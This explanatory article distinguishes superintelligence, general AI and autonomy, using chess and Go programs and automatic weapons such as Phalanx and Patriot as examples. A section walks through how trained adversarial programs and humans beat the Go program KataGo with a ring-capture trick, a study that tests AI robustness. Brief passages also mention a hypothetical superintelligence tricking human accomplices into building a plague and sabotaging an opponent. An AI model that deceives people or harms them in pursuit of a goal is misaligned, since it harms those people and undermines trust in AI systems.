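# Superintelligence, Human-Level AI and Autonomous Machines: How They Differ

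## What superintelligence, general intelligence and autonomy mean

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive fields, from proving theorems to negotiating a contract. The term mostly comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called "human-level AI", is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Autonomy, a different kind of property, is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving each step. A dishwasher running through its programme has some autonomy, and so does a missile that steers itself toward a target.

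Superintelligence, general intelligence and autonomy are different things, though people often treat them as stages of one development. Autonomy neither requires great intelligence nor follows from it. Confusing the two causes particular trouble in discussions of military technology, because some weapons have long been able to fire without a human order for each shot, and people can mistake this ability for great intelligence.

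### From "ultraintelligent machine" to "superintelligence"

Later definitions of superintelligence descend from one by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design one better than itself, that machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected this to happen soon. According to *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), Good guessed 1978 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) and moved the date to 2000 in the 1965 paper.

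Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used "superintelligence" for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Good's definition covered only machines, while Bostrom's could also include cultured brain tissue. Bostrom's was also less demanding, because Good required the machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities. Bostrom's examples of fields were scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He did not list arithmetic, at which computers of the 1990s were already far better than people.

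Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shortened the definition to "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". Later writers tend to quote this version, including Sotos (2021) in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. Each part of the definition settles some cases of what counts as a superintelligence but leaves others open.

"Any intellect" covers more than computers. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, listed a network of computers and a human brain with extra circuitry among the possible forms. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but he argued that they are not intellects and do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

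"Greatly exceeds" raises two questions: exceeds whom, and by how much? The 2014 wording mentions only "humans". The 1998 paper specifies the best human brains, and a machine that beat the average person at everything would not meet that test. For the size of the gap Bostrom gives no number, but Chalmers offers a rough ruler with three grades:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
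- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, which Chalmers equates with superintelligence, is far above human level, say at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

A machine slightly better than every living expert at everything would therefore be AI+ and still fall short of superintelligence.

*From AGI to ASI*, a later paper from Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), measures the gap against human labour. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The system should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The paper specifies 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the human standard. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence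 by building one and asking it. A machine far better than every individual scientist but less capable than a whole research field could meet Bostrom's 1998 definition but not this stricter one.

A superintelligence must outperform humans in "virtually all domains of interest", a condition that loose uses of the word tend to ignore. The condition allows a few gaps. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, illustrates superintelligence with a diagram of twenty fields in which the machine beats humans in seventeen. A system that excels in only one or two fields doesn't qualify. Sotos calls such a system a "savant", though the more usual term is a narrow system, and gives the pocket calculator and software that predicts how proteins fold as examples. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, the program for the board game Go, for the same reason. Some writers call such systems "narrow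 superintelligence". Sotos objects that this corrupts the definition, and the objection is sound because breadth is part of the word's meaning.

### Where general intelligence fits

AGI is as broad as superintelligence but less capable. Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They note that current AI models already surpass people in many respects but lack generality, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many things. "Human-level" therefore describes the minimum level of most of its abilities, some of which will be well above it. A system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would fall between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence, and they choose not to draw finer distinctions.

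*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) uses the term differently, taking the word "general" literally. Humans have only a subset of the abilities that a fully general intelligence would have, so on this reading human-level AI can fall short of AGI, and AGI is the same as superintelligence. The argument is consistent, and its point that humans are not fully general is fair. But it measures generality against everything any mind could do, whereas most discussion of AGI measures it against what people do. The human standard keeps AGI and superintelligence distinct, so we can ask how far a given machine is from each.

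### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, each a different way for an intellect to outdo a human one. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions in full.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the example of a working software copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Chalmers would not count this as superintelligence. *The Singularity* treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. An average mind running at ten thousand times the normal speed stays at the grade Chalmers calls AI.

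A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any cognitive system today. Bostrom's 2014 book therefore allows in principle that an organisation could be superintelligent, which he had denied of companies in 1998, though no existing organisation comes near the threshold. In 1962, Good had described a similar system of machines that would communicate so closely that it would be a matter of definition whether there were several or one. This would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members have to talk. Adding more intellects is not simply equivalent to making one faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary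 people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner.

Quality superintelligence is probably the form most people have in mind. It is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", and Bostrom explains it through the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee could not follow a legal contract even with more time or the help of a thousand other chimpanzees. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* points out that an AI on limited hardware might think no faster than a person and still be superintelligent in quality. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom thinks each form could eventually lead to the others, which is why the book treats them as one subject.

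### What the definition leaves out

The definition doesn't mention consciousness because Bostrom deliberately left open whether a superintelligence has subjective experiences. Chalmers goes further and stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces. His reason is that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

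Superintelligence does not imply a body either. Sotos separates a "central system", which has some degree of intelligence, from the "peripheral systems" through which it changes the world, such as weapons, laboratories or an internet connection. A central system without any peripheral systems is like a patient with locked-in syndrome, who can think but cannot move or speak, and it cannot do anything to anyone. Conversely, a modest intelligence with powerful peripheral systems can do great harm. Sotos's example is Stalin, who was not superintelligent but commanded the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. He could not have done this in Switzerland, where he would have had the same brain but no such apparatus.

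From this, Sotos concludes that people should worry about the peripheral systems first and superintelligence second at most. This further claim is weaker. Sotos also retells Bostrom's scenario in which a superintelligence designs a plague and tricks human accomplices into making it. An intellect that can persuade people may acquire equipment it did not start with. So intelligence and the power to act are separate, but great intelligence might be a way to get that power.

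Superintelligence does not imply hostility either. The machines Good described in 1962 were to help eliminate disease and give sensible economic advice. When Sotos writes of a "malevolent" superintelligence, he means a harmful one, because a badly chosen goal could do the same damage as malice. It is less clear whether the term implies good judgment. In 1998 Bostrom listed "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence surpasses humans, but in his 2014 book he says that a society with greater collective intelligence need not be wiser, if wisdom is the ability to get the important things roughly right. On this view, a very capable intellect may lack good judgment without being malicious.

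A machine can meet the definition of superintelligence and still do as it is told. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make. Chalmers ends the quotation there, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thus treated control as a condition that might or might not hold, separate from the machine's intelligence. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), arguing that such a machine would not be humankind's tool. He may be right, but that is a prediction about how superintelligent machines would behave.

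Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, although people sometimes take the word to imply unlimited power. Their reason is that physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations would limit it like anything else.

### Competence, breadth and autonomy as separate scales

Most of the confusion goes away if one separates three properties of a machine. Competence is how well it performs a task compared with humans, breadth is how many different kinds of task it can perform, and autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding or approving each step. Superintelligence is defined by the first two, and means very high competence across a very wide range of tasks. The table places four examples on all three scales.

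| System | Competence | Breadth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Modest: an attentive person could do the same by hand | One task | High: it switches the heating day and night, and nobody approves |
| Pocket calculator | Far above any human | Arithmetic | Almost none: it waits for each key press |
| Human clerk | Ordinary | Wide: letters, schedules, complaints, a new filing system next week | Limited: a supervisor signs whatever goes out |
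| Superintelligence that only answers questions | Far above the best humans | Virtually all cognitive fields | Very low: it answers and stops, and people decide what to do |

These rows show that a high place on one scale doesn't imply a high place on another. The calculator is extremely competent but has no breadth or autonomy. The clerk has breadth but no more than ordinary competence, and needs someone else to sign the letters. The thermostat has more autonomy than the clerk, although it can do almost nothing.

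Only the bottom row is hypothetical, and the idea is old. Good wrote in 1962 of "futuristic oracles" and thought that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations. The same essay has an example from the other end of the autonomy scale, the homing missile, which at that time pursued its target persistently without understanding anything. Good used it to answer the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, arguing that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives.

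An oracle, a machine that only answers questions, can still have a large effect. Sotos counts words among the peripheral systems and cites Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped start the American Revolution. Low autonomy therefore does not guarantee safety. The oracle's autonomy is still low, however, because a person decides, perhaps foolishly, whether to act on its answers. Its calculations run without supervision, but so do a calculator's, so this does not make it more autonomous either.

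The other doubt is about vocabulary, because some definitions of AGI include autonomy. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, rejects "human-level AI" as too vague (which humans, and at which abilities?) and describes AGI as a combination of properties, including high autonomy and high generality. In its table of grades, full AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at expert level or beyond. Including autonomy makes some sense when asking which machines could replace human workers, since a worker who needs approval at every step saves little labour. It is a handicap when comparing machines as different as a chess program and an air-defence gun, because evidence that a machine acts alone can be mistaken for evidence that it is generally intelligent. That evidence is weak, since even a thermostat acts alone.

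### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call one intellect better than another. The main objection to the concept of superintelligence is that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Chalmers presents this objection as the possibility that there are many ways of evaluating a thinking system, none of which deserves to be *the* measure of intelligence. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and many psychologists infer a general factor, *g*, from this. But a pattern among humans need not extend to machines. Critics of Bostrom's book raise the same objection. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three different conceptions of it in the book.

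The complaint applies to arguments that treat intelligence as a single quantity that a machine can have twice as much of. The definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on such a quantity. It refers to cognitive performance, which can be compared one field at a time without a common unit, such as by who proves more theorems, whose diagnoses are more often right, or who negotiates better terms. If a machine does better than the best humans in every field on a list, any overall score that averages the fields will rank the machine first, whatever weight each field receives, so people who disagree about what intelligence is will still agree on the ranking.

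The word "virtually" complicates this slightly. If the machine is ahead in seventeen of the twenty fields in Sotos's diagram and behind in three, and every lead and lag is the same size, humans come out ahead overall only if those three fields carry more than half of the total weight. Someone could hold that view if the three were, say, moral judgment, humour and friendship. They would be disputing which domains are "of interest", which is a real disagreement but a much narrower one than whether intelligence exists.

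"Greatly" is harder to defend, because it requires measuring how much better something is as well as ranking it, and nobody knows what it would mean for a poem to be twice as good. The labour test of Genewein and colleagues measures superiority in any field by the number of experts and years of work that the machine's result would otherwise have taken. They also refer to the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. This score is a single number, so the claim that no single quantity can be defined is too strong. But its weights may not match what people care about, and the paper uses it only as a loose guide, conceding that real systems may have jagged profiles, strong in some areas and weak in others.

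Chalmers replies by dropping the word "intelligence" and speaking of particular capacities, such as programming or some specific kind of reasoning. Every link between these capacities then needs evidence. Chalmers expects that a measure of intelligence might correlate well with the capacity to calculate and less well with wisdom, and warns that links familiar from humans may be missing in artificial systems. For example, a person who plays brilliant chess is probably good at some other things too, but we would have to check whether the same is true of a machine.

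## Chess and Go programs: better than any human at one thing

A machine can play brilliant chess and be unable to do anything else. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It searched huge numbers of positions and scored them by criteria its programmers and their chess advisers had written. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) remarks that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

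The same approach did not work for Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, no scientist could find good rules of thumb for judging a Go position, so the programs had to learn for themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself.

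In 2017 DeepMind applied this kind of self-play to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, beat Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. "General" here means three board games in which two players take turns and see the whole board. DeepMind used the same training method for all three games but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each, so the copy that learned chess could not play Go.

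### Measuring the lead over humans

Chess players use Elo ratings to turn a difference in strength into a prediction about results. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, and the formula gives the average number of points per game that a player should score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If a player's rating is 400 points higher than the opponent's, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.909. With a lead of 800 points, the exponent is −2 and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 0.990, so the weaker player would score about one point in a hundred games. Each further 400 points cuts the weaker player's expected score by a factor of about ten.

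The gaps between the best human chess players are small. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as world number one in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. Carlsen's expected score against either of them is 0.517 per game.

The best programs are much further ahead, but it is hard to say how far. Stefan Pohl, who publishes a rating list for chess programs, rated Stockfish 19 at 3905 in November 2026. Subtracting Carlsen's rating gives a gap of 1,101 points and an expected score of 0.998 for the program. At that rate Carlsen would draw about one game in 280 and lose the rest.

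However, the figure of 1,101 is only a rough indication, because the two ratings come from different scales. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating on a list would not change any prediction. Humans and programs would have to play each other regularly to share a scale, and they don't. Pohl fixed Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculated the other programs' ratings from there. The list's unit is "Celo", for computer Elo, because realistic human ratings for programs no longer exist. Other lists give different numbers. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, by Banks (2026), Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on one list and 3829 on another, though these lists cover two variants of chess with rearranged starting positions.

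Thinking time is a common measure for comparing chess programs with people. When the Stockfish team released version 11 in 2020, it estimated that the program, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would be level with the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds for the whole game against the champion's two hours. This is the developers' own estimate, not a match result, but Stockfish has become stronger since.

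### Grades of superhuman performance

"Superhuman" can mean anything from slightly better than the champion to unbeatable. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry from 2016 with several contributors, sets out five grades. Each describes a machine's performance within one domain, meaning one class of problems:

- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
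- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: impossible to do better.

The 1997 version of Deep Blue was at best weakly superhuman at chess, since it lost one of its six games against Kasparov and drew three. Today's Stockfish is strongly superhuman but not optimal. Its developers compare versions by playing pairs of games from the same opening, with each version playing white once. They report that version 19 wins more than three times as many pairs against version 18 as it loses. Both versions therefore lose some pairs, which a perfect player would never do.

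The grade "optimal" matters because in some games, such as tic-tac-toe, a careful human can always draw, so not even a superintelligence could beat that player. If a superintelligence had to be strongly superhuman in every domain, tic-tac-toe would make superintelligence impossible. Yudkowsky's entry therefore requires it to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, while Bostrom's definition allows a few exceptions by saying "virtually all". Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage the other player, because the real world offers more options than choosing a square. Stockfish can only produce moves, though it has some autonomy because nobody approves them during a game.

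Stockfish has the second-highest grade in chess and is subhuman at nearly everything else, including draughts. Raising its rating by another thousand points would bring its chess closer to optimal, but would not be progress toward superintelligence.

### Putting breadth into a formula

The Legg-Hutter score directly rewards breadth. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is any task in which a system takes actions and receives observations and numerical rewards in return. In one of their examples, the system guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up and receives a dollar for each correct guess. Guessing "one" every time is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent system would notice if they were biased and change its guess. Chess is also an environment, with moves as actions and a reward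 for winning.

Their formula for the universal intelligence of a system π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect to earn in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate. Because there are infinitely many, they cannot all count equally, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) weights each one.

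K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

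Legg and Hutter justify this preference with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. When people are asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, they answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

A toy version of the score has three environments with complexities of 1, 2 and 2 bits, which give them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A specialist earns the full reward in one environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

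| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The specialist does its task perfectly but scores less than half as much as the generalist. Even if its one task were environment A, it would score only 0.5.

For Deep Blue the result is far more extreme. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add only 2^(−1000) to the score, or about 10^(−301). Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low. They rank it below a simple learning program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. This program would play chess very badly, but it would pick up simple patterns in a great many environments that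 Deep Blue would miss.

The ranking makes sense as a measure of breadth, but it does not show whether a machine has passed human level, because Legg and Hutter do not know how high a person would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses, so they think people might score no higher than some learning programs.

### Objections to the formula

One objection is that nobody can compute K. Finding the shortest program for something requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. Legg and Hutter concede this and answer that their formula is a definition, not a test. They compare it to randomness. Nobody can check a sequence of numbers for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check it for many. Similarly, one could test a system on a sample of randomly generated environments. In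 *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a practical test, which they describe as "not straightforward". The objection therefore limits how precisely anyone can measure universal intelligence, but it does not refute the concept.

The score's dependence on the reference machine is more damaging. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program, but even a 10-bit change can alter a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the toy example, suppose that another reference machine needed 1 bit to describe the specialist's environment and 3 bits for each of the other two. The weights would then be 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. The specialist would score 0.5 and the generalist 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45, so their ranking would be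 reversed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this in 2007 but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large it can be. Leike and Hutter give nearly all the weight to an environment that rewards a system normally while it follows one particular policy, but never again once it departs from that policy. The policy can be any that a computer can carry out, even "do nothing", so a system that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also bring the score of AIXI, a theoretical system that by construction achieves the maximum score on a given reference machine, close to zero. They do this by putting almost all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full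 reward.

Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs "unnatural", but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for a natural one that could be used to exclude such machines. Other critics question why simple environments should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

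These objections show that the formula does not give every machine one objective score. They are a much weaker case for ranking the specialist above the generalist. In the toy example, the specialist scores higher only if its single environment carries more than 60 per cent of the total weight. Someone who wants to call a chess program highly intelligent on this measure would have to treat chess as more important than everything else combined.

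### How bad Go beats a superhuman Go program

Even in its own field, a program can on average be far better than people and still make mistakes no competent person would make. The best evidence comes from KataGo, a free Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. KataGo can compete with top professionals even without looking ahead, and with enough search it is much stronger than any of them.

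In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers practised against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against themselves, and training them took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The best attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The attacker did not win by playing well, and human amateurs beat it.

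Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. A human would see this coming. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the capture. More search helps somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

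This result also shows a limit of Elo ratings. A score of 97.3 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so the formula would rate the attacker far above KataGo, which is itself stronger than every professional. Yet amateurs beat the attacker. A single number per player cannot represent results that form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

People can use the trick too. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, learned it from records of the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The trick worked even when the bot had a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

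KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won almost no games. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated program, and it won 47 per cent of games with a slightly different version of the same trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after another year of training and tried two more. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. They trained a new attacker against each repaired program. The table shows the results when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move.

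| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these attackers still used rings. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. It won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version, though it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply. The repairs did increase the computing power needed for attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little computation. But the repaired programs kept failing against variations that make little difference to a human, who can learn the defence from a short explanation.

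This weakness makes it arguable whether KataGo is superhuman at all. "Strongly superhuman" means better than all humans by a significant margin. KataGo is far better than the best professionals against anyone who plays ordinary Go, but a person who knows the trick beats it nearly every time. It therefore meets the definition in its average play but not in its worst, and it is unclear from the grades which of the two they measure. Yudkowsky's entry sets a stricter standard for superintelligence: if a human can think of a better plan for reaching the machine's goal, that is strong evidence that a superintelligence would not follow the worse one. KataGo fails this standard even in Go, its only field, because it misses a danger to the ring that an amateur can see.

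Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed like an easy setting in which to make a program reliable. The rules allow an attacker only a limited set of moves, and the programs are far stronger than people and train entirely by playing against an opponent. The researchers expect reliability to be harder to achieve in open-ended, real-world settings.

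## Phalanx and Patriot: weapons that fire by themselves without general intelligence

Since 1980, navies have used Phalanx, a gun that can fire by itself, to defend ships against missiles and aircraft that have got past their other weapons. One mount holds a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radars and a computer. The current version fires 75 rounds a second and carries 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of firing.

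Phalanx can fire without a human order for each shot because there is so little time to stop an incoming missile. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in five or six seconds. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship.

### How Phalanx picks a target

In automatic mode, Phalanx goes through the same steps each time:

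1. **Search.** One radar sweeps the area around the ship and picks up moving objects.
2. **Test.** The computer works out each object's speed and heading from successive radar echoes and compares them with set criteria. The object must be coming closer, and its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum. It must also be heading for the ship or be able to turn and hit it. The computer discards everything else.
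3. **Track.** A second radar follows an object that has passed the tests, and the computer predicts where it will be when the rounds arrive. A round needs about a second to travel a kilometre, and in that time the missile moves about 300 metres.
4. **Fire.** The gun shoots at the predicted position.
5. **Correct.** The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it.

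The gun stops when the target breaks up or no longer meets the criteria, and the system resumes its search. Phalanx never identifies the object. It cannot query an aircraft to check whether it is friendly, so a friendly jet flying fast toward the ship could meet the same criteria as a missile.

People make the important decisions before any missile appears. Engineers wrote the criteria, the operator can adjust the speed limits within a fixed range, and the ship's officers decide when to switch on automatic mode. In manual mode the computer selects a target, but a person must fire. During an automatic engagement the operator can still order the gun to hold fire, though five seconds may not be enough time to notice a mistake and give the order.

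In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar-guided missiles. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, hitting the Missouri with four rounds. A human gunner might have held back because a friendly ship was in the line of fire, but Phalanx had no rule for that situation.

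Phalanx is highly competent, since it is much better than any human gunner at hitting a fast missile, and in automatic mode it is also highly autonomous. But it does only one job, and it works much like a thermostat, by comparing a few measurements with set limits.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a ground-based system, shoots down aircraft and missiles at much longer range than Phalanx. Its job is also harder because friendly aircraft often fly in the same airspace as its targets. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by speed, height and flight path, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Patriot can also send a coded radio signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. In one mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the computer launches unless an operator stops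 it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed it was heading for them. The Tornado did not reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

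A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide instead of only those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little outside information. Their training had focused on reacting quickly to generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

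On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). An officer who believed a missile was on its way ordered the crew to ready the launchers. This was not an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched two missiles once the launchers were ready.

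The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The system had done well against ballistic missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. But the panel found that its operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot faced few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. With that many flights, the system was likely to misclassify an aircraft eventually, even if such errors were very rare.

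Rigid rules and misplaced trust explain much of the harm, although faulty equipment and poor communications also contributed. Neither case involved a machine that was too clever. The Patriot's computer applied criteria that did not fit the situation, and it could not consider, as a well-informed person would have, how unlikely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was. Human approval did not save the Tornado, because the crew had little to go on except the computer's classification.

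### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The main US rules for such weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The Pentagon replaced it in January 2023 with a new version, the policy's first major update. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original, reviews the new version in *NOTEWORTHY*.

The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines three terms:

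- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, choose the moment to fire and steer itself to the target.
- An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon that lets operators step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

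The 2012 directive used "human operator" in its definition and called the supervised kind "human-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is unchanged.

A supervised weapon is still autonomous under these definitions because it chooses its own target and fires unless a person stops it. A semi-autonomous weapon does not fire until a person has picked a target.

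The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2021 position, similarly defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates the weapon, it compares what its sensors detect with a general description of a target and attacks when the two match. The Red Cross emphasises that the user doesn't know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. It also regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, even though a mine that explodes when someone steps on it has almost no intelligence. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, does not apply to mines.

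Neither definition requires a weapon to understand or learn anything, unlike British and Chinese definitions that do.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but most new ones need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. Those officials must check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

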